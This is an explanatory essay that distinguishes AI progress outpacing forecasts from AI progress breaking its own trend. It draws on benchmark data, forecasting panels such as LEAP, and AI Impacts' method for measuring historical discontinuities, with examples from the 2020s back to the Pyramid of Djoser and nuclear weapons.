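# Faster-than-forecast AI progress versus discontinuous AI progress

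## Two different claims about fast AI progress

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly in the 2020s, and people who discuss its pace often conflate two claims. The first is that AI improved faster than forecasters expected. The second is that AI progress jumped above its own earlier trend. Whether the second claim is true doesn't depend on anyone's forecasts, because it compares AI progress only with earlier progress.

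An invented example shows the difference between the two claims. Suppose the best AI score on a test was 20 points in one year, then 30, 40 and 50 in the next three years. Continuing this straight-line trend gives 60 in the fifth year. A forecaster who thinks the easy gains are over predicts 52, and the result is 60. The forecast was 8 points too low, but the score followed the trend. Now suppose the result is 75 instead, and the forecaster had predicted 75 after hearing about a new training method. The forecast was right, but the score is 15 points above the trend.

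The 8 points are a forecast miss, a gap between an outcome and what a named forecaster expected. The 15 points are a trend break, a departure from the earlier trend. A trend break can be a jump (a one-off rise above the trend), a change of pace (a lasting change in the trend's slope), or both. Researchers usually measure a jump by how long the earlier pace would have taken to produce it, which here is a year and a half.

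### How AI progress becomes a curve

Most of the evidence for either claim comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers give to different AI models to compare their scores. GPQA Diamond, for instance, consists of PhD-level science questions, and FrontierMath of very hard mathematics problems. However, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) warns that many models may have seen benchmark questions during training, which would inflate their scores.

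A single benchmark is useful only for a limited time. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview, Rein says that models usually start out doing poorly on a benchmark, then improve, and on some benchmarks reach a ceiling. Most benchmarks cover one domain or tasks of similar difficulty, so they don't track progress over many years. Researchers who wanted a longer view had to compare the simple problems of 2017 with the much harder ones of 2025 and judge the difference by eye.

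METR, the research organisation where Rein works, avoided this problem by measuring tasks in human working time. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) explains the resulting graph. The horizontal axis shows a model's release date. The vertical axis shows its time horizon, which is the length of software task, in the time a human would need, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so a straight line means that the time horizon doubles at regular intervals. METR put the interval at about seven months, or slightly more than a tripling every year, and noted signs of a shorter interval among recent models.

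To draw such a line, a researcher first has to decide which models to include. Researchers usually include those that advance the frontier, which is the best result any AI model has reached by a given date. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, includes a model only if it scored strictly higher than every earlier release. The researcher then fits a line, y = a + bt, where t is the date, y the score and b the pace of progress. The standard method is to choose the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. That line is the trend, and extending it past the last point shows where the earlier pace would have led.

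The frontier moves only when someone releases a better model, so on a graph it always rises in steps. A sudden step breaks the trend only if it carries the frontier well above the trend line, or if the steps that follow climb more steeply than before. A straight line may also be the wrong shape for the trend. Epoch AI tested eight curves by fitting each one only to earlier models and checking how well it predicted later ones.

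On three of Epoch AI's four measures, progress had sped up relative to a straight line through the data from 2023 onward. This is a claim only about the curve, because the calculation doesn't involve anyone's expectations. The speed-up coincided with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. Developers train these models, by rewarding good answers, to work through a problem at length before replying. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without this training immediately gives a wrong answer, a sugar cube. The reasoning model checks a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues before answering that it is a coffee bean. The extra steps use more computing power for every question.

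### How expectations become numbers

A claim about forecasters depends on an accurate record of what they forecast. People are bad at remembering what they failed to imagine. In *Exponentially counterintuitive*, Kucharski recommends writing predictions down, even privately, and comparing them with what happens.

The organisers of a forecasting panel put the same precisely worded questions to a group of people, ask for probabilities or numbers, and store the answers until the outcome is known. A large current example is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute set up to run for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of experts (including computer scientists and economists), members of the general public, and "superforecasters", people whose past forecasts have proved accurate. The questions go well beyond test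 scores. The fourth round, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, also covered company valuations, hiring and the building of infrastructure.

Bengio and colleagues report a typical forecast from the institute's work, in which experts gave a 50% chance that AI models would reach 55% accuracy on undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2027, and 75% by 2030. A 50% forecast is a median, meaning the forecaster thinks the true figure is as likely to land above it as below. A result somewhat above the median is therefore ordinary and only weak evidence against the forecaster. A result far outside the range the forecaster thought likely is much stronger evidence, as is a run of results that all land on the same side of the median.

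Forecasters can also predict a break in a trend. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers asked how likely AI was to soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. That acceleration would be a large change of pace, but it should not surprise anyone who had given it a 90% probability.

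### Surprise with and without a trend break

Whether forecasters were surprised and whether the trend broke are separate questions, so there are four possible combinations, all of which occur in ordinary life.

| | The trend held | The trend broke |
|---|---|---|
| **Forecasters were not surprised** | Someone puts $100 in a drawer every month and has $1,200 after a year. | A new bridge cuts travel time abruptly, on a date that planners announced years before. |
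| **Forecasters were surprised** | Compound interest leaves a saver with about four times the sum the saver expected. | A lottery win multiplies a bank balance overnight. |

Compound interest is the case people most easily mistake for a trend break. Suppose a saver deposits $1,000 at 7% a year. The first year brings $70 in interest, and the saver, assuming $70 every year, expects to have $3,800 after forty years. The account actually holds almost $15,000 by then. The balance grew by the same 7% every year, so its history is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, with no break in the trend. Kucharski gives the rule of thumb that something growing by x% in each period doubles in roughly 72/x periods. At 7% a year, the balance doubles about once a decade, which makes it about sixteen times larger after forty years.

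Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at the AI developer Anthropic, thinks many observers of AI make the saver's mistake. PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data* reports a September 2025 analysis in which Schrittwieser compared talk of an AI bubble with the first weeks of Covid-19. Schrittwieser argued that anyone who extended the exponential trend in those weeks could see the scale of the coming pandemic, but that most politicians and journalists did not. As an Anthropic employee, Schrittwieser has a stake in the matter, but the argument is still a useful example because it attributes the surprise entirely to observers' habits and assumes no change in the curve.

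The bridge is the reverse case. For decades the trip around a bay takes fifty minutes, and on the morning the bridge opens it drops to fifteen. The engineers who published the opening date, and probably the new travel time, expected the drop, but a visitor who hadn't heard about the bridge would be surprised. The event's row in the table therefore depends on whose expectations we use. Its column is the same for the engineers and the visitor, provided they measure travel time in the same way and compare it with the same past.

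### Takeoff, and definitions that merge the two claims

The distinction matters in arguments about takeoff, the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. The speed of a takeoff is how much calendar time it takes. A takeoff is continuous if capability follows one curve throughout, however steep, and discontinuous if capability leaves that curve in a sudden step. *Continuity Assumptions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates this with drawings of two cliffs. One is a true step, with nothing between the bottom and the top. The other looks the same from a distance, but up close it is a very steep slope with every height in between.

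Even careful writers sometimes include surprise in the definition of continuity. One example is *Takeoff*, part of the first chapter of *AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie and colleagues, 2024), a textbook from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA). *Takeoff* distinguishes speed from continuity and points out that a fast takeoff could be continuous and a slow one discontinuous. But it then summarizes speed as how quickly AI becomes superintelligent and says that "continuity can be thought of as a measure of 'surprise'".

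This can fairly be read as correct. The textbook is discussing whether one can extrapolate from current trends, and for someone who forecasts by extending the trend, a forecast miss and a trend break are the same event. The sentence is probably a memory aid for students, written with that kind of forecaster in mind. But it doesn't specify whose surprise counts, and many forecasters do not simply extend the trend. Some expect a slowdown, and others know that a bridge is about to open. Read literally, the definition would make the saver's account discontinuous and the opening of the bridge continuous.

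CeSIA's textbook cites nuclear weapons as a discontinuous jump in explosive power, which is a sound claim about the curve. Defining discontinuity by surprise would make the answer depend on the observer. The bomb would be nearly continuous for the Manhattan Project physicists, who had spent years working towards it, and highly discontinuous for most of the public, who learned of it in August 1945, even though the curve was the same for both.

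News coverage can merge the two claims too. An MIT team led by Neil Thompson and Matthias Mertens examined how well AI handles thousands of real tasks from the US economy and found steady improvement. HyperAI's *AI may overtake human workers sooner than thought*, a news item on the study, describes the result as a "smooth, predictable rise rather than sudden, unpredictable surges" that would catch workers off guard. The study can establish that the rise is smooth, but whether it catches workers off guard depends, as with compound interest, on whether they or their employers follow the data and extend the line.

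Bengio and colleagues similarly use the term "emergent capabilities" for both claims. Their glossary defines these by forecasters' expectations, as capabilities that arise unexpectedly in training and are hard to predict. Their chapter on the outlook to 2030 instead applies the term to sudden jumps in the performance curve. Its example is adding large numbers, at which models improved sharply once users prompted them to work step by step. A graph of the models' scores is enough to show this jump, but finding out whether it surprised anyone would require forecasts from before the change in prompting.

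## How often AI progress has beaten forecasts

A researcher can judge whether a forecast missed only if it has a date, a known source, and an outcome that is hard to dispute. Most opinions about the pace of AI lack at least one of these, so the usable record comes mainly from a few contests, panels and surveys, the oldest of which began in 2021.

### Three ways to measure a miss

If a forecaster's median for a benchmark score on a certain date is m and the actual score is x, the simplest measure of the miss is the difference in points, x − m, which is positive when the forecast was too low. A second measure is how many months earlier or later the score arrived than the date for which the forecaster's median was x. A third is the result's percentile in the forecaster's stated range, meaning the probability the forecaster had given to a score of x or lower. If a result is at the 99th percentile,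 the forecaster had allowed only a 1% chance of anything higher.

These measures can disagree, as they did for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that experts on the panel (LEAP) gave median forecasts of 31% for the best score at the end of 2025 and 55% at the end of 2027. They answered in the summer of 2025, when the organisers listed a best score of 19%. The question covered three tiers of problems, with a quarter of the problems at advanced undergraduate level and the rest harder. The best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

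The experts' median forecast, made only months ahead, was almost 10 points too low. It was also about ten months too late, since a straight line between their two medians rises one point a month and reaches the actual score of 40.7% in October 2026. But the typical expert had given a 25% chance to a score above 41.3%, so the result fell within the middle half of that expert's range, just below the upper edge.

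Nine months later, progress was ahead of the forecasts on all three measures. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) puts the best FrontierMath score in September 2026 at 94%. Interpolating between the experts' median forecasts gives about 40% for that month, so the actual score was about 54 points higher. The experts' median for the end of 2030 was 75%, so the result came more than four years early. It was also above the typical expert's upper quartile for 2030, which was 93%.

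How far progress beat expectations depends on whose forecast is used. The 40.7% at the end of 2025 was 10 points above the LEAP experts' median, but 14 points above the public's median of 27% and outside the public's middle range of 20% to 35%. It was less than a point above the 40% that respondents to another survey, run by the group AI Digest, predicted around the start of the year. Todd, who also sits on the LEAP panel, was more cautious than the experts about the end of 2026, predicting 32% when their medians imply roughly 43%, but much bolder about 2030, predicting 97% when their median was 75%.

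### The early contests

Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, and a research group opened a forecasting contest in August 2021. Forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays for accurate probabilities, predicted what the best score on four benchmarks would be on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each question had a prize pool of $5,000. The two best-known benchmarks were MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems with free-form answers, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level.

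Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared Hypermind forecasters' predictions with the first year's results. On MATH they predicted 12.7% and the outcome was 50.3%, a level they had not expected until 2025. On MMLU they predicted 57.1% and the outcome was about 68%. Both results fell in the far tail of the forecasters' distribution. The 11-point MMLU miss was only slightly larger than the FrontierMath miss of 2025, but it fell at a much more extreme percentile because the Hypermind forecasters had given a narrower range. On the other two benchmarks, which tested computer vision, progress was somewhat faster than forecast at recognising actions in videos and somewhat slower at classifying images altered to fool the model.

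Forecasters predicted that the record score on the MATH benchmark would be 12.7% on 30 June 2022. That day, Google published a score of 50.3% for its Minerva model, up from the previous record of about 7%. If the forecast had been for a day earlier, it would have been too high.

Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, which is also a reason to discount the MMLU result a little. Eli Lifland, one of the participants, later estimated that without the limit there was perhaps a 40% chance the outcome would have fallen inside Lifland's own 90% range. The limit doesn't explain the miss on MATH. Steinhardt had paid another forecasting group, Samotsvety, about $2,500 for a MATH forecast without that limit, and the June 2022 score was already around the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026.

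Steinhardt also suspected that the median machine-learning researcher would have done worse than the contestants, and recalled someone calling MATH pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. He may well be right, but those researchers had not registered any forecasts to check this against.

Forecasts were more accurate in the second year. Steinhardt registered personal forecasts in July 2022 and compared them with the results in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). The MATH result was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. Forecasters on the public site Metaculus did about equally well. Hypermind's forecasters had MATH within their range but were far too low on MMLU for the second year running.

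In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a broader exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts predicted developments in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The institute has since scored 38 of the 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to four AI outcomes.

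| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' forecasts were too low on all four, though they gave the QuALITY outcome a nearly even chance. The superforecasters were much further off and missed badly on the olympiad result. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, so the superforecasters' weakness was specific to AI.

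The participants who underestimated AI progress overestimated progress in green technology, so they were not generally pessimistic about technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and domain experts expected $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Both groups also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least thirty times as much in 2024 as they did.

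### The current record

LEAP is the largest ongoing source of AI forecasts. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) lists its experts as 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. LEAP also includes 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

A survey in late 2025 asked experts to predict the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed on 20 December, five years earlier than predicted. Todd gives an even higher figure of 53% for the end of 2025. However, a reader pointed out in a comment under the institute's article that the 33% came from only 15 problems,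 of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Each problem was worth almost 7 points, so the experts' 14% amounts to two solved problems. The experts did underestimate progress, but a difference of three problems is weak evidence that they were off by five years.

METR's time horizon gives a finer measure. LEAP uses a stricter version, with a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and began when the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That passed the public's median more than seven months early and was 18 minutes short of the experts'. Todd had predicted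 6 hours and in October still considered this on track.

Individual forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a mid-January forecast of the 50% time horizon for the whole of 2026. By early March, the forecaster considered it clearly too low.

Todd compared forecasts from several groups with 18 months of results, up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. By Todd's rule of thumb, what they expected within six months took between 6 and 18 months.

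Forecasters have underestimated AI companies' revenue and the use of AI at work, as well as test scores. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Of Todd's own five forecasts, three had ranges that included the actual result, and two were much too low, partly because Todd doubted that a recent speed-up would last.

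The company leaders are the hardest group to score because they rarely attach a probability or a precise test to a date. *Introducing LEAP* collects several of their statements. In December 2024, Elon Musk, who leads the AI company xAI, called it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. It did not. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and that period has another year left.

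Reviews done before a forecast's deadline, such as Todd's, are biased toward finding forecasts that were too low. A benchmark record can only rise, so a forecast for December 2026 is certain to be too low once the record passes it, but nobody can establish that it was too high until December is over. Todd's median of $225 billion for revenue at the end of 2026, for example, may prove too high, but that could not yet be judged in October.

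### A famous problem, 28 years early

The forecast that missed by the most years was about mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences answered a survey that asked when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem like the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes in 2000. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

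The solution came in 2026, 28 years before the researchers' median date of 2054. That median is compatible with either a 1% or a 15% chance of success by 2026, so it doesn't show how unlikely they thought such an early solution was.

LEAP offers better evidence. In August and September 2025 its organisers asked experts for the probability that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially assist in solving one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the median forecasts as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Interpolating puts even odds at around 2037, about eleven years too late. The gap between 2037 and 2054 may be partly due to LEAP's looser wording and to AI progress between the two surveys. The median LEAP expert gave a 10% chance to an event that happened more than a year before the 2027 deadline, and Todd had given it 7%.

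The experts also disagreed widely. A quarter of them had put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter at 10% or less. Some of the low answers reflected the prize's rules more than AI's abilities. Several respondents pointed out that at least two years must pass between publication of a solution and the award of the prize, and concluded that 2027 was almost impossible however much AI improved.

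### Forecasts that were too high

AI Digest's survey of forecasts for 2025 is a good test of whether AI always beats forecasts, because its respondents already expected rapid progress. Most of the 421 respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and X posts, and half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results at the end of the year. About a third of those who answered each question also gave an 80% range, which should contain the outcome four times out of five.

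| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; a human expert scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
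| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

Across the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of respondents' ranges contained the outcome, almost exactly what good calibration requires. The share for OSWorld may be out of date, because Epoch AI later raised the OSWorld score from 66.3%. Respondents' forecasts were too low for Cybench and OSWorld, about right for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, and too high for SWE-bench Verified. Respondents also expected more public concern about technology than there turned out to be.

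The SWE-bench forecast was 7 points too high, although most of the ranges still contained the result. Some respondents had used an outdated record of 55%, when OpenAI's o3 had already reached 71.7%, which should have lowered the median. Others argued that developers were optimising heavily for this benchmark and that scores tend to climb fast in the middle of the scale. Epoch AI considers these arguments broadly right and has no firm explanation for the shortfall. Even counting every problem that any model it tested had solved, the total is 87%, just under the forecast.

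*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, also predicted too high a score on SWE-bench. It describes month by month how AI might automate AI research and become superintelligent, and it includes many checkable figures. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own work by pace, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. In the scenario, the SWE-bench score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%.

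Lifland and Kokotajlo initially estimated that events overall were moving at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026, with more data, they revised this to about 75%. A year of the scenario takes about eighteen months at 65% and sixteen at 75%. The 65% estimate gives equal weight to each category of prediction. A simple average over all the individual predictions gives 75% for the same early data, but they consider that method less reliable.

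Individual items vary widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late. The 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the model behind the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the project originally published, which contained an error. Revenue later rose well above the forecast. Todd notes that the scenario gave the largest AI company $38 billion for September 2026, when Anthropic was at around $65 billion.

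Progress at 65% or 75% of the pace in *AI 2027* is slower than the scenario, but not necessarily slower than its authors' median expectations. The scenario described the course of events they considered most likely, which came earlier than their median dates. The error is also small by the standards of the field. Todd rates *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the period, even though it predicted faster progress than occurred.

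Forecasts that AI would have only small effects on the wider economy have also held up. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large change in GDP or employment by late 2026, and there has been none. It is too early to judge the longer-range forecasts about jobs. LEAP's median expert expects white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, against 6.8% if the earlier trend continued. Amodei warned in May 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years.

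### Why many misses can amount to one surprise

Many of the misses in AI forecasts are related, so they don't count as independent evidence. Epoch AI notes that scores on its five benchmarks rise and fall together across models, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying capability. A forecaster who underestimates that capability will be too low on most of the benchmarks at once.

How surprising the results of the 2022 tournament were depends on how closely the four AI outcomes were linked. The superforecasters gave them probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000, and anyone who had believed those odds would have to conclude that something was badly wrong with their view of AI. But better reasoning in language models raises all four scores. In the extreme case, an AI good enough for olympiad gold would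 be certain to achieve the other three results, so the chance of all four would equal the chance of the gold medal alone, 2.3% or about 1 in 43. For the domain experts, the same calculation gives 1 in 500 if the outcomes are independent and about 1 in 12 if they are fully linked. For both groups, the actual probability lies between the two figures.

Statisticians express the same idea as an effective sample size. If every pair among n misses has a correlation of ρ, the misses give as much information about the forecasters' average error as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent misses. With a correlation of 0.5, chosen only for illustration, ten misses count as 1.8 independent ones and a hundred count as just under 2.

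Asking more people doesn't solve the problem, because they tend to make similar forecasts. When LEAP's organisers compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, about what chance would produce. A FrontierMath result that surprises all four groups is therefore evidence of one shared error rather than four independent ones.

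Revenue is the most likely example of a surprise separate from benchmark progress. AI Digest's respondents predicted the benchmarks well but expected only about half the revenue that the companies achieved in 2025, so underestimating the models' test scores can't be the main reason for the error. Part of the gap came from the survey's outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple within the year, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, while actual revenue reached $30.4 billion.

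## How a jump off the trend is defined and measured

The mathematical definition of continuity cannot settle whether AI progress jumped, because the answer depends only on how someone draws the graph. A curve is continuous if its height changes by as little as you like over a short enough stretch of the horizontal axis. AI results are separate data points. Drawing the frontier as steps puts a break at every new record, even one that beats the last by a tenth of a point, while joining the same points with straight lines makes the graph continuous, even where a record rose by fifty points.

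Continuity is also a poor guide to whether the next result is predictable. The post *Continuous takeoff is a bad name* gives two examples. An S-shaped curve is continuous, but it is very hard to extrapolate from only the part before the bend. A few steps of a staircase with equal steps are enough to predict the rest, even though the staircase is discontinuous. The post argues that the real dispute is over how closely future AI progress will resemble past progress, and proposes the words "historical" and "ahistorical" instead of "continuous" and "discontinuous".

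### The size of a jump in years

AI Impacts, a research project on how advanced AI might arrive, uses a definition that does compare new progress with old. It calls a jump a discontinuity and measures it in time. As AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains, the size of a jump is the number of years the earlier trend would have needed to produce the extra progress:

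size of the jump = (new result − extrapolated result) / earlier progress per year

Suppose an index of AI ability has been gaining 10 points a year and stood at 100 a year ago. Extrapolating that trend gives 110 for today. If a new model scores 125, the jump is (125 − 110) / 10, or 1.5 years.

AI Impacts' researchers do the same calculation in a different order. In their example, the last record was 600 units, set five years ago, and progress had been 2 units a year when a new result reached 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate but took 5 years, so the jump is 95 years. The formula gives the same answer, since the extrapolated result is 610 units, which is 190 below the new result, and 190 / 2 is 95.

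If the trend is exponential, we use ratios instead of differences. The size of the jump in years is log(new result / extrapolated result) divided by log(yearly growth factor). For a quantity that doubles every year, a result four times the extrapolated one is a jump of two years.

This definition doesn't count progress that only catches up with the old trend. If a record stands for a century and one invention then adds a century of progress at the old rate, the jump is zero, though people who lived through the lull would probably call it sudden. The definition also needs at least two earlier results, because a single point has no rate. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* excludes first-ever steps for the same reason. For example, the first scooter of a new brand takes the number of such scooters from zero to one, which is an uninteresting change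 even though it equals infinitely many years of progress at the earlier rate.

### Four shapes that can look alike

The table gives four invented series of yearly scores. All of them reach 100 in year 4.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady trend | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 |
| Jump, then the old pace | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 | 125 | 135 | 145 |
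| Lasting change of pace | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 | 120 | 140 | 160 |
| Smooth acceleration throughout | 51 | 64 | 80 | 100 | 125 | 156 | 195 |

The steady trend has no jump. In the series with a jump, the jump equals 1.5 years of progress and comes in year 5. The series then gains 10 points a year again and stays 15 points above the old line.

The change of pace is harder to detect. The score of 120 in year 5 is a jump of one year. In year 6 the average rate since year 1 has risen to 12.5 points, so the extrapolated score is 132.5 and the jump is only 0.6 years. After two consecutive results above the trend, AI Impacts' researchers start a new trend, so they would find no jump in year 7. By then the score is 30 points above the original line, a lead of three years, but no single result was a jump of more than one year.

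In the accelerating series, each score is 25% higher than the last. The score rises from 100 to 125 in year 5, as it does in the series with the jump. A researcher who recognised the exponential curve in years 1 to 4 would expect 125 and find no jump, but one who drew a straight line from year 1 to year 4 would find a jump of about half a year's progress.

AI Impacts' measure therefore detects abrupt rises above the trend. It detects a change of pace only through the first results after the change, and it doesn't detect smooth acceleration if the researcher picks the right curve. The measured jump also depends on how often results arrive. Someone who saw the third series only in years 1, 4 and 7 would compare 160 with an extrapolated 130 and report a three-year jump.

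Progress can speed up sharply without a large jump off the trend. Cars with jet engines raised the pace of land speed records from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour a year, one of the sharpest changes of pace in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). But no record was more than ten years ahead of a straight line through all the earlier ones. The estimates for book production in Western Europe are fifty or a hundred years apart, and the researchers measured five jumps in them, four worth over a century. They did not consider any of these a clear break, because with such widely spaced data a result can easily be a hundred years ahead of a rough trend. The printing press had a clearer effect on the pace of book production, whose doubling time fell from 104 years to 43.

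### AI Impacts' search for historical jumps

AI Impacts collected cases to estimate how often technologies jump, as a starting point for thinking about AI. The researchers gathered about ninety suggestions from friends, questions on Facebook and Quora, and Google searches for pictures of abrupt graphs. They also offered rewards, which Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* put at $50 to $500 for a strong example. They pursued the suggestions that seemed likely to contain a jump and for which they could find data, and excluded measures that nobody tries to improve, such as the number of live fish in Times Square. This produced 38 trends in 21 areas, including bridge spans, particle accelerators and deaths from syphilis.

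For every data point, a researcher decided what the trend had been up to then. The researchers treated trends as linear or exponential unless the data very clearly followed some other curve, and leaned towards exponential in doubtful cases. They calculated the trend's rate from only the first and last points of the period they had chosen, without fitting a line to the points between. They recorded every jump equal to ten or more years of progress at that rate, and called those of a hundred years or more large. They called a jump robust if a researcher judged it a clear departure from a well-established trend.

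In the latest version of the study, 20 of the 38 trends contain at least one jump of ten years or more. In all, 63 events produced 88 such jumps, and ten of those events produced jumps that were both large and robust. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* says the number of events is more informative than the number of jumps, because one event can cause jumps in any number of similar trends. For example, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic caused jumps in the trends for both passengers and bombs.

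| Year | Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | about 8,500 |
| 1858 | SS *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | about 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | about 2,100 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | about 1,300 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude of a man-made object | about 230 |
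| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | about 350 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Length of a bridge span | about 130 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| 1987 | The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 | Highest superconducting temperature | about 140 |

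Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contain at least one large, robust jump. The average trend had about a 0.1% chance of such a jump per year, and these jumps account for about 14% of all progress.

Several famous inventions are missing from the table. Penicillin caused no jump in American deaths from syphilis. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend in cotton cleaned per worker, though the data are poor. An AI Impacts follow-up, *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, offers a partial explanation. Fast but little-known progress often came just before a major invention, and it reduced or eliminated the jump the researchers had expected. For example, explosive flashes developed for the Manhattan Project were already far brighter than searchlights 15 to 20 years before the first lasers.

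Only two of the trends concern AI. Between 1984 and 2018, the rating of the best chess program never jumped ahead by ten years of progress at the trend's rate. Its most noticeable rise, in 2007, equalled a little over five years. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and made deep learning famous, was also less than ten years ahead of trend, but that comparison uses only two earlier years of contest results.

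Jumps often came with a change of pace. Katja Grace (2020), who co-wrote the study, looked quickly over the 38 trends and found a sharp change of pace in 15. In 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. If the pattern is real, a jump is a reason to expect further fast progress instead of a return to the old slope. Grace warned that the observation needs checking before anyone relies on it.

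### Nuclear weapons

The largest robust jump of modern times in the study is in explosive power per kilogram, measured relative to TNT. Early gunpowder, around the year 800, had about half the power of TNT, and the best chemical explosive of 1942 had 1.85 times its power. That is a 3.7-fold improvement in 1,142 years, or one doubling about every 600 years. The plutonium bomb of 1945 had about 4,500 times the power of TNT. This was some 2,400 times the previous record, or a little more than eleven doublings, and at the old pace it would have taken about 6,800 years instead of three.

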